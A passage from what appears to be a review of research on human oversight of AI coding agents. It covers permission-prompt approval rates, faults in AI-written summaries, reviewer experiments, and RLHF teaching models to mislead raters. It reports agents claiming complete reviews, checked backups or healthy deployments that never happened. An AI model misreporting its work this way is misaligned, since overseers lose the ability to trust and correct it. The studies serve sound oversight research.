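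Participants' confidence varied little between tasks or between successes and failures. Average confidence for each task was between 3.83 and 4.50 out of 5, however hard the defect was to find. It was 4.08 for the merged classes, which almost everyone got wrong, and 3.83 for the mixed letters, which half of the participants got right.

Other tasks contained a visible defect that made the required checks fail, with a comment pointing to the problem. Participants had to deal with these defects because they could not finish until the checks passed. A visible failure might also have made them more suspicious afterwards, as the theory of complacency predicts. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible one, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11.

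The second figure comes from only six people, and it is far below the 39% that participants managed before they had seen any visible failure. The drop may not show that alertness wears off after a single success, because a fading burst of alertness should return people to their starting level, not below it. The researchers call the result suggestive. They tried to adjust for task difficulty, but chance or the mix of tasks probably still explains part of the gap.

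Some participants also had reasons for not checking more carefully. One said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have put in more effort if the tasks had mattered. This roughly follows the cost-of-checking rule, and it limits how far the 39% applies to people protecting their own code. The participants' confidence is harder to excuse this way, because someone who knowingly skips a check to save time should be less sure of the result, and most of them were not.

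### One dangerous command among many

The largest experiment on permission prompts comes from Anthropic, which sells the agent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom an outside research firm recruited for what it presented as a coding study. Partway through each session, in an environment built for the test, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was about whether they would approve a dangerous command.

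Only 143 of the testers rejected the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. With this many testers, sampling error is small, and the plausible range is about 12% to 16%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier behind auto mode, which blocked 937 (89.0%).

The company reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers rejected 6 commands that the classifier had allowed. The remaining cells can be calculated by subtraction.

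| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company used both the human and the classifier and stopped any command that either rejected, it would stop 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier catches alone, or about one extra command in 176, and 76 points more than the human catches alone.

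Human review adds so little partly because testers did worst on the commands that the classifier missed. They rejected 14.6% of the commands that it blocked and 5.2% of those that it allowed. If testers and the classifier had made their mistakes independently, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but they caught 6. Their failures overlapped more than chance would produce, although people often defend human review on the ground that people and machines fail in different ways. One explanation is that some dangerous commands closely resemble ordinary ones. But Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, one or two of them could account for the whole pattern.

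The sum of 943 is also correct only if testers would behave the same way with a classifier beside them, which was not tested. They might read even less carefully, knowing that something else was checking, or more carefully if the classifier handled the routine commands and left them three prompts a day instead of a hundred.

It isn't clear how far the 13.6% applies to people at their own computers. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had no database to lose and little reason to read each prompt carefully. If they thought the firm was judging their coding, it made sense to approve prompts quickly and get on with the work. People whose own files are at risk have more reason to read, though they don't have an evaluator watching them.

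Anthropic reports how many testers rejected the one dangerous command each of them saw, but not how many harmless commands they rejected. If they also rejected 13.6% of the harmless commands, they could not tell the two apart. If they rejected 3%, the company's figure for permission prompts in real use, their d′ was about 0.8, which is poor but better than guessing. The comparison with the classifier also leaves out false rejections, so a program that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

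The company also had an interest in the result. It published these numbers to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and a low catch rate for human reviewers supports that decision. This doesn't make the count of 143 wrong. An outside firm recorded the approvals, and the gap between 14% and 89% is too large to come from small choices in the analysis. But the company chose which commands to plant and what kind of session to plant them in, and both choices affect the catch rate.

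Testers caught about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain the drop, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures describe different people. Those who had answered 50 or more prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start, or may have been working on jobs that set off many routine prompts. Seeing fifty harmless requests in a row could also lead a reviewer to expect another, even without fatigue. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign the dangerous command to appear early or late before each session, and make sure that everyone got far enough to see it.

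The decline, whatever its cause, can't be the main reason for the low catch rate, because even testers who saw the dangerous command early approved it about 83% of the time. A shorter session or a break would not have prevented most of these approvals.

### A game full of threats

People do much better when they know what they are looking for. In an online game, players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, published by the game's developer on scalex.dev, covers more than 40,000 plays and about 409,000 decisions. The average player caught about 66% of the malicious commands, nearly five times the paid testers' rate.

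The gap is even wider for the most obvious attacks. Players caught 88% of the "obviously destructive" commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk, while Anthropic's testers caught 14% of planted commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous. The two sets of commands may differ, and so may the people, since many players came from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Still, the comparison makes it unlikely that the professional testers simply couldn't recognize a destructive command, and more likely that most of them weren't looking for one.

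The game gave players strong reasons to check commands, because it was about catching threats, it deducted points for mistakes, and about 34% of the commands were malicious. The testers saw only one dangerous command in a whole session and had other work to do. Research on rare targets predicts a large difference between these conditions, but the data don't separate the effect of rarity from the effects of the warning, the score and the absence of a competing task.

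Players succeeded partly because they were more willing to reject commands. They blocked 45% of requests to delete a folder of generated files, which a programmer might do before any fresh build, and 59% of requests to change an internal download address. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% of all players did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Another 7% approved everything.

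Some of the game's threat labels are debatable. Players split almost evenly over a command that displays the settings file of the user's command line. The command exposes secrets if the user keeps passwords in that file, as some programmers do, and is otherwise harmless. The game counts approval as a miss, but a player thinking of their own computer could be right to approve it. As with the backup folder, the danger depends on facts that the command doesn't contain.

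Players improved over the first few commands but approved more threats towards the end of a play. The developer suggests fatigue as a possible cause, but also mentions that players may have rushed as time ran out. Rushing seems at least as likely, since a play lasted only about ten decisions on average. The 40,000 plays can't be counted as 40,000 people, because anyone could play again with some knowledge of the traps. The developer presents the project on scalex.dev as a game and doesn't claim that it is an academic study.

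Its most useful finding is that players most often missed a threat hidden behind a harmless-looking command, `npm run analyze`, which 65% of them approved. The command runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze", which might normally be a tool for measuring the size of a program. In the game, the script also sent the tool's output to an outside server. The command doesn't show this, so players who read only the request could not have caught it.

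But the game displayed the script, including the outside address, in the agent's history just above the prompt. A familiar script name concealed three of the game's threats in this way. Players approved these 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that sent data out or ran foreign code. Even people who were looking for threats, with the evidence a few lines away, often judged the command by its name.

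## What AI-written summaries leave out or change

A script's name, such as "analyze", is about the shortest summary it can have. The administrator's one-line summary, "Remove old files and restart services", gives her a little more information but still leaves out the database. Researchers can measure how often AI-written summaries are faulty by comparing each one with its source, without involving reviewers. Finding out whether readers notice the faults takes separate experiments.

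A summary can leave something out, include something invented, generalise too far, change the emphasis or tone, or describe work that the agent never did. The table illustrates each fault with a made-up sentence about the disk clean-up.

| Fault | Faulty sentence | Contents of the plan or trace |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Clear logs, caches and temporary files, then restart services." | The plan also deletes `/srv/db-export-old` |
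| Invention | "Delete last year's log archive." | The folder holds database files, not logs |
| Overgeneralisation | "Delete files that are no longer needed." | The folder has not changed since March |
| Changed emphasis or tone | "Routine housekeeping, including an old export folder." | The deletion is permanent and frees 140 GB |
| False claim of work | "Confirmed that a second backup exists, then deleted the folder." | The agent never looked for a second backup |

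The false claim about the backup is also an invention, but it is about the agent's own actions. The trace records those actions, so a program can often check such a claim without understanding the task. To check for the other faults, someone usually has to judge what the source means and which parts matter.

### Omissions and inventions

Some of the most detailed counts of these errors come from medicine. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 turn transcripts of primary-care consultations into notes. They ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, mostly to compare instructions to the model, and recruited 50 doctors to check the 450 notes sentence by sentence. A sentence in the note counted as an invention if nothing in the transcript supported it, and a sentence in the transcript counted as an omission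 if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. Either error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Sentences checked | Faults | Major faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 |

The percentages are per sentence, and the average note had 29 sentences. There were almost two major omissions for every three notes and almost one major invention for every five. The 3.45% is a share of all transcript sentences, including those with no clinical relevance, so the notes must have left out a larger share of the relevant ones. An earlier study that Asgari and colleagues cite counted an average of four omissions in notes written by people, and GPT-4's notes averaged 3.8.

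The rates depended heavily on how the researchers set up the task. With one structured set of instructions, 25 notes contained 4 major inventions and 24 major omissions. When the model first broke the transcript into short facts and then wrote the note from them, the counts rose to 25 major inventions and 47 major omissions. An agent that condenses a long trace in stages might lose information similarly. Another set of instructions produced no major omissions. However, the researchers were refining instructions for their own product on a small set of consultations, and the results might be worse on new consultations.

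No single error rate from research on medical summaries can be applied to a plan for a server. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for such research, gives a range of reported invention rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, and the figure from Asgari and colleagues is the lowest. Knowing where errors occur may help a reviewer more than knowing the rate. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, which covers 100 emergency visits, found that different types of error may appear in different parts of a summary. In the primary-care notes, major inventions were most common in the treatment plan, which sets out what colleagues and patients should do next.

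### Overgeneralisation

A summary can include every finding and still overstate how widely the findings apply. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes: from a result about particular people to a claim about a whole group, from past tense to present, and from a description to a recommendation. One original reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option".

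Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When the researchers asked only for a summary, the number rose to 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 46 for DeepSeek, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for Llama 3.3. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies raised the number for most of them. It rose from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek and from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o, but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

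Peters and Chin-Yee also compared some of the models with experts who summarise medical research for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' summaries of the same articles (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.7).

The measure is strict enough to count a change from "was associated with" to "is associated with" as an overgeneralisation, and the researchers did not judge whether the broader claim was true, so many of these changes would probably mislead nobody. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and current ones may behave differently, but most of the newer models tested overgeneralised more than the older ones.

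In an agent's report, a small change of wording can matter more than it does in a science summary. For example, an agent might observe that no program has opened certain files for a week but write that "these files are no longer needed", which is a prediction about the company. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent was investigating why a program played no sound. An assessment it had delegated suggested that one component might not be receiving audio, but the agent's final report stated as fact that the component "doesn't carry audio data". The user therefore had no reason to consider other causes.

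### Emphasis and tone

Changes of tone are harder to count because someone has to judge the source's tone. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four small or older models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. They used GPT-4o-mini to label each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the label changed in 21.86% of cases. Despite its title, the study tested no users.

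Reversals between positive and negative were rare, occurring in no more than 4% of any model's summaries. Nearly all the other changes were to or from neutral. A change from negative to neutral is the most worrying for someone reviewing a plan, because it can turn a warning into a plain description. This change occurred in 9% to 13% of the news summaries, depending on the model. But changes from neutral to negative were almost as common in those summaries, and in product reviews the models most often toned down praise, so they did not consistently make things sound better. Some of the changes may be labelling errors, because a long, mixed interview and a three-line summary of it are not equally easy to classify.

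Alessa and colleagues also tested whether summaries favour the start of a text. They divided each source into thirds and calculated how similar each third was to the summary. In 5.94% of cases, the summary was clearly closer to the first third than to the middle one. They don't report how often the reverse was true, so this figure doesn't show how strong the preference is, but average similarity was highest for the beginning with every model. If agents' summaries also favour the start, they would tend to tell reviewers less about the changes an agent plans to make, because an agent usually looks around first and makes changes later. In the clean-up plan, for example, the agent starts by measuring folders and doesn't delete the backup until step six.

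### Agents' reports of their own work

*MCAIR* (2026) defines a false completion report as one that leads the user to believe the agent has done the task as required when it has not. An agent that takes a shortcut and clearly says so has reported faithfully, even if the user wanted something else.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested this separation in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents built on 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review collections of files, for example to check a billing service for security problems, and to explain how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted into each model's working context, so an agent had no technical reason to leave any out. The researchers checked the tool logs and counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent.

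In 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file completely unread. Another model compared the reports from these runs with the list of unread files:

| Report after an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

The first two kinds of report are misleading, and they make up 80% of the total. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, and more capable models did no better. In a further experiment, agents read more files when they were made to delegate parts of the review to other agents. But when a review was still incomplete, between 83% and 100% of the reports concealed the gap, depending on the model.

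These are not rates for everyday work, because Smyth and colleagues designed large, tangled collections of files after finding that simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. Both studies offer explanations that they did not test. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look successful, whether or not the work is finished. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models may overgeneralise because human raters prefer confident, widely applicable answers.

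Yang and colleagues took 435 reports from real programming sessions that developers had agreed to share and checked every claim they could against the session record. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%). They caution that this figure describes their sample and is not an estimate for all sessions in the collection.

Many of the claims they describe came with real evidence, but the evidence supported a different claim. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the user's request was unfinished. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had been run on the previous version. A reviewer who asked either agent for proof would have received a genuine test result. To find the error, the reviewer would have needed to ask what the test had covered,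 as the successful participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment did.

In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. That share may be inflated, because users who see the same error again will challenge "it works now" but may not notice a wrong explanation. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20,574 sessions, also leaves out misreports that nobody noticed. It identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done, and 22.6% of these involved an inaccurate report by the agent. Corrections and objections became less frequent over time, but the share that involved inaccurate reports grew.

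Studies of pull requests give a more favourable picture. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes to a project, with a description for the reviewer. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 pull requests by five agents and found a clear mismatch between description and code in 1.7%. Their score relies on rough signs, such as a description that mentions tests when no test file changed. In a sample they checked by hand, the score missed nearly half of the clear mismatches, so the true rate is probably higher. The measured rate ranged from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Among 432 full or partial mismatches they classified by hand, 45% of the descriptions claimed changes the agent had not made, and 22% left out significant changes it had made.

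*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) used language models to measure how similar descriptions were to the code changes, and agents scored slightly higher than people. But similarity mostly reflects subject matter, so an agent that correctly names the payment module and wrongly claims to have fixed it could still score well. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents were better than people at describing individual commits (single saved sets of changes), but worse at summarising a whole pull request. If the same is true of plans, an agent's description of a single command may be more dependable than its one-line summary of all eight steps.

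The rates of 1.7%, 37% and 80% are compatible because they measure different things. The 1.7% rate counts only clear mismatches between a description and the code. The 37% rate counts any unsupported claim in a report, including claims about tests and deployments that leave no trace in the code. The 80% rate covers only demanding reviews that the agent had already failed to complete.

### Stated reasons

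A trace can show whether an agent opened a folder, but not why the agent decided to delete it. The agent may write that it chose the export folder because of its age when it actually chose it because of its size. Researchers can test for this by changing one feature, such as the size, and checking whether the decision changes while the stated reason stays the same.

Smyth and colleagues distinguish this from false reports of actions. They cite earlier research on explanations that omit what drove a model's answer, including Yanda Chen and colleagues' 2025 paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. A reviewer can therefore be misled about why an agent acted even when the account of what it did is accurate.

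### Why an average error rate misleads

Summaries that keep the same share of a trace's steps can differ in how often they omit an important one. For example, a summary that keeps 95% of a 40-step trace drops two steps. If one of the 40 steps deletes the only backup, and every step is equally likely to be dropped, 5% of summaries will omit the deletion. A good summariser would drop only routine steps, so none of its summaries would omit it. But a summariser that looks for a common theme might be more likely to drop the deletion than other steps, because it fits the theme least. If it were ten times as likely to pick the deletion as any other step each time it dropped one, 37% of its summaries would omit the deletion.

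The danger may also come from a combination of steps, such as deleting the backup and then restarting the database. Even if a summary omitted steps at random, it would leave out at least one of those two about 10% of the time, and the remaining one might look harmless by itself.

A similar problem affects reports with a single false claim. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) paraphrases a forum post by a user who discovered that an agent had not updated one of the 15 files it had reported updating. The report was right about the other 14, but the user could not tell from it which file to check.

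Errors can also cluster in some reports, which an average error rate doesn't show. Yang and colleagues tested an automatic checker on 2,356 claims from 409 of their reports, which had about six checkable claims each. The checker's published scores imply that 484 of the claims (about 21%) were false or unsupported. If these were scattered at random, roughly 70% of reports would contain at least one, but only 37% of the full sample did, and 57 reports had three or more. A reviewer who finds one false claim therefore has good reason to distrust the rest of that report.

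None of these studies shows whether summaries drop unusual or harmful steps more or less often than ordinary ones. In the clinical notes, doctors rated 17% of the omissions as major, but they did not rate the importance of what the notes kept, so it is unknown whether important sentences were more likely to be left out.

Smyth and colleagues come closer, because they planted defects in the files. When all the evidence for a defect had reached the agent, its report still left the defect out 17% of the time. Serious findings can therefore be lost between the trace and the report, though the agent may not have recognised some of the defects. There is no matching figure for trivial findings. A direct test would give a model two versions of the same trace, one with a harmless deletion and one with a harmful deletion at the same point, and compare how often its summaries mention each deletion.

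## Experiments on what reviewers notice when they read summaries and explanations

A summary that omits a deletion does harm only if the reader then approves the deletion. Readers can also miss a deletion that the summary mentions.

For AI agents, the most direct evidence on what readers miss comes from three small studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). The studies used Magentic-UI, Microsoft's research agent, which can browse the web, run code and handle files. Its trace contains the plan, a description of every action, a short summary of each group of actions, and screenshots of the browser. At the end, the agent adds a final answer and explains how it got there. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some knowledge of agents. Nearly all of the researchers work at Microsoft,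 but their results are not favorable to the company's system.

### Errors that people missed while multitasking

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, as a busy user might. They asked the agent to add a Hawaiian pizza to an online cart, save every tuna appetizer on a recipe site to a file, and calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again.

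| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 9 | 1 |
| Recipes | 10 | 5 |
| Aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

Participants working with the agent got 16 of 31 attempts wrong. This figure doesn't measure how often people caught the agent's errors, because the agent never did the tasks alone and nobody knows how many errors people stopped along the way. The 16 also include attempts in which participants noticed an error but couldn't fix it.

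In the one failed pizza order, an incorrect log misled the participant, who had added side dishes. The log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

Most of the recipe errors occurred because the agent didn't scroll down to the site's appetizer section, although the section's heading was visible. With the aquarium passes, the agent often couldn't find the youth price and estimated it instead. Six participants got an estimated price. Three of them noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching then.

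Several participants looked mainly at the final result, and several others investigated only if something in it seemed wrong. That approach is bad at catching an estimated ticket price, because the total still looks plausible. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway. Nine of the 12 participants found the trace wordy, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful parts.

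### A flowchart, a cited text and a checklist

The researchers then tried three shorter ways of presenting a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A cited text explained the answer in prose, with links to screenshots. A checklist marked each requirement for a correct answer as met or not, then listed the agent's assumptions. The researchers wrote all three by hand, so the results show what a well-made summary might achieve, but not what a model would produce.

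Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before, judged whether the agent's answers were correct. They had access to the full trace throughout. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Presentation | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited text | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
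| Checklist | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 8.7 minutes |

People accepted all 12 right answers shown with the checklist, so it didn't simply make them suspicious. But the comparison between formats is weak because each format had its own tasks, only two of which had wrong answers. One hard-to-spot error among the flowchart's tasks could account for most of its low score. People also spent over two minutes longer with the checklist, and the extra time may have helped as much as the format. After the study had begun, the researchers also decided to accept "insufficient information" as a correct judgement for some tasks.

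A checklist could still plausibly work better than a flowchart because it shows what the agent failed to find and where it could have chosen differently, as well as what it did. One participant preferred the checklist for this reason and felt that the other two presentations conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any".

### Why a sensible process is weak evidence

Six participants who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that its steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". People often judge a colleague's work the same way, but a summary of the process mostly describes the approach, and many errors happen while the agent carries it out. For example, "Looked up ticket prices and calculated the saving" describes equally well a run in which the agent found the youth price and one in which it made the price up.

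A sensible-looking process may be only weak evidence that an agent's answer is right. Suppose that 30% of an agent's answers are wrong, and that its process looks sensible in 95% of the runs that end in a right answer and 85% of those that end in a wrong one. A reviewer who sees a sensible process should then lower the estimated chance of an error only from 30% to about 28%. The process would be much better evidence if wrong answers usually came from strange plans. The experiment by He and colleagues suggests that wrong answers often come from sensible plans, because about a third of the runs with a top-rated plan still ended in a wrong result.

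Looking at the process does help reviewers catch errors in the plan itself. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent was supposed to find reviews by parents, and its flowchart had no step for checking whether a reviewer had children. The administrator reviewing the disk clean-up could notice that no step checks for a second backup, but she couldn't learn from a list of sensible steps that the folder contains a database.

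Supporting evidence, like a sensible process, can lead reviewers to accept a wrong answer. Four participants gave the evidence they were shown as part of their reason for accepting one. Others missed a problem because they didn't open every screenshot attached to a claim, or wrongly believed they had checked thoroughly.

A full trace contains the details that a summary leaves out, and the participants whom the researchers asked ranked Magentic-UI's full trace as the best of the four displays for checking an answer. Yet only half of the participants used it, and they referred to it just 14 times in 105 judgements. A long trace makes each check take more effort, so people may reasonably decide not to read it.

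Reading the whole trace wouldn't have been enough either. Part of a trace is the agent's own description of its actions, and the log of the pizza order described the cart incorrectly. The trace also follows the path the agent took. One participant complained that reviewers can check only this path, though the agent might have used many other sources on the web.

### A checklist linked to the full trace

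The last of the three studies measured how well people judge answers when they have a full trace, and whether adding a linked checklist helps. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from an agent running on GPT-5, half of them wrong. For four answers, they had the full trace and the agent's final summary. For the other four, they also had a checklist with green, yellow and red marks. Each item linked to the relevant part of the trace. The researchers balanced the tasks and their order between the two interfaces, which makes this comparison fairer than the one between the flowchart, the cited text and the checklist.

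| Measure | Full trace | Trace with checklist | Hedges' *g* (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' *g* expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that researchers can compare seconds with percentages or ratings:

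g = J × (average with checklist − average without) / standard deviation

J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate such differences. When participants caught an error, the checklist saved them 41.2 seconds, and their times had a standard deviation of about 61.7 seconds. Dividing −41.2 by 61.7 gives −0.67, and multiplying by J, which is 0.97 here, gives −0.65. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. These labels don't indicate how certain the difference is.

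With only 12 participants, none of the differences is very certain. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, and the interval for time saved includes zero. The interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero. That rise is also the largest of several differences the researchers calculated, which makes it the one most likely to be partly due to chance.

Separate counts for right and wrong answers can also be calculated from the published averages. Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with the full trace and 13 of 24 with the checklist. Accuracy rose only because they rejected two right answers with the full trace and none with the checklist. So the checklist may have saved time and prevented some false rejections, but in this sample it didn't help participants catch more wrong answers.

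The marks may have raised people's confidence. The researchers based each mark on the agent's own account, so a requirement wrongly recorded as met in the trace got a green tick. One participant said the ticks made the system look 100% confident. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also noticed that people often checked parts with clear right and wrong answers, such as the arithmetic, but missed an error elsewhere. In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment, too, most failures involved no check aimed at a specific risk.

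The 54% could be higher or lower in ordinary use. Participants could search the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which several said they wouldn't bother to do in daily life. On the other hand, a timer turned red after five minutes, and accepting a wrong answer had no bad consequences for them. Participants also judged finished research tasks, where a mistake can still be corrected, whereas the administrator has to decide before the folder is deleted.

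### People who read AI summaries of search results

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports far larger experiments, in which 2,004 people viewed mock pages of web search results on publicly debated topics, some with an AI summary. People who read a summary moved towards its position in their attitudes, intentions and policy support. Their attitudes shifted more when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle. An agent's one-line summary usually appears above its plan, so it may similarly influence how people read the steps below.

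This experiment compared people who saw a summary with people who saw none. It shows that a summary can change people's conclusions even when other results are on the same page, but it does not show that the summary led them to a different conclusion from the one its sources support. Separating these effects requires a design like that of *First Impressions* (2026), which shows shoppers real product descriptions, customer reviews and AI summaries in stages and examines how much each source influences their opinion of the product and their intention to buy, including when the summary and reviews conflict.

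Summaries don't always reduce effort. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Rolon-Merette and colleagues in which Google's AI Overviews did not lower users' cognitive workload. This may be because people who distrust a summary read both the summary and the search results.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An explanation gives reasons for an answer, whereas a summary condenses it. Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations don't stop people from accepting an AI's mistakes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suspected that those explanations had been too much work to check. Reading a paragraph of reasoning about a text, for example, can take as much effort as reading the text itself.

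In one experiment, participants had to decide which of four exits was the right way out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so participants who saw the path could find the mistake by following it.

Among 340 participants, the drawn path made no clear difference in small or medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people with the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. This mostly fits the rule that explanations help when they make checking much easier. A small maze is easy to solve unaided, so the path saves little effort, while tracing a line through a huge maze is far quicker than solving it. However, the researchers had also predicted a benefit in medium mazes and didn't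 find one.

The researchers then kept the same mazes but changed the explanation. One group got the same path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", and did no better than people who got no explanation. The list contained all the information needed to find the mistake, but people had to trace each direction on the maze to use it. Another 15 people saw a path that turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion. That group was very small, but the result suggests that people rarely accept an error they can plainly see.

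In an experiment with 114 people, participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze than when they earned one cent. So at least some overreliance in these experiments occurred because participants chose to put in less effort, not because they couldn't find the error.

The maze is an unusually favourable case, though, because a line that reaches the exit without crossing a wall must be right, and the simulated AI did not hide the error when it drew a faulty path. An agent's statement that a folder is "old" doesn't show whether the company needs it, and the agent may leave out the detail that matters. In the disk clean-up, the nearest equivalent to the drawn path would be a list of the folder's files beside step six, with the database files highlighted, which would make the check easy. A longer paragraph about why the folder is safe to delete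 would be closer to the written path.

### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

Readers who can't check an explanation may judge it by its style. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people a language model's answers to exam or trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now several generations old. Most participants lacked the knowledge to judge the exam answers, and the researchers told them not to look up the trivia.

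The researchers used AUC to measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models' internal confidence, taken from the probabilities they assigned to their answers, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations did not convey.

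In a further experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations of three lengths. Long ones were typically 64 to 115 words, short ones were 24 to 34, and the briefest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In signal detection terms, length changed their threshold for believing an answer but not their sensitivity. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

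People also trusted answers less when the explanation began with "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the stated certainty happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's confidence better predicted which answers were right.

But the people answering exam questions still didn't choose more correct answers. They had learned which answers to doubt but didn't know the right ones, and when they overruled the model they were right only 33% of the time. A reviewer of an agent's plan is in a better position, because rejecting a bad step doesn't require knowing a good one. A well-founded "I am not sure what this folder contains" could be enough to make the administrator open the folder. The experiment doesn't test this, since its participants had nothing similar to inspect.

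### Answers trained to win approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If raters miss some errors, the training could reward answers whose errors are hard to see, as in the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

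Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the idea on two small models of the time. They hired 35 people to judge answers to questions about long stories within three minutes and 10 students to judge programs within ten minutes. For the stories, they tried two rewards, one based on ratings of similar answers and the other on general chatbot ratings. For the programs, the reward was for passing two easy tests, which imitated how people had checked code in a pilot study.

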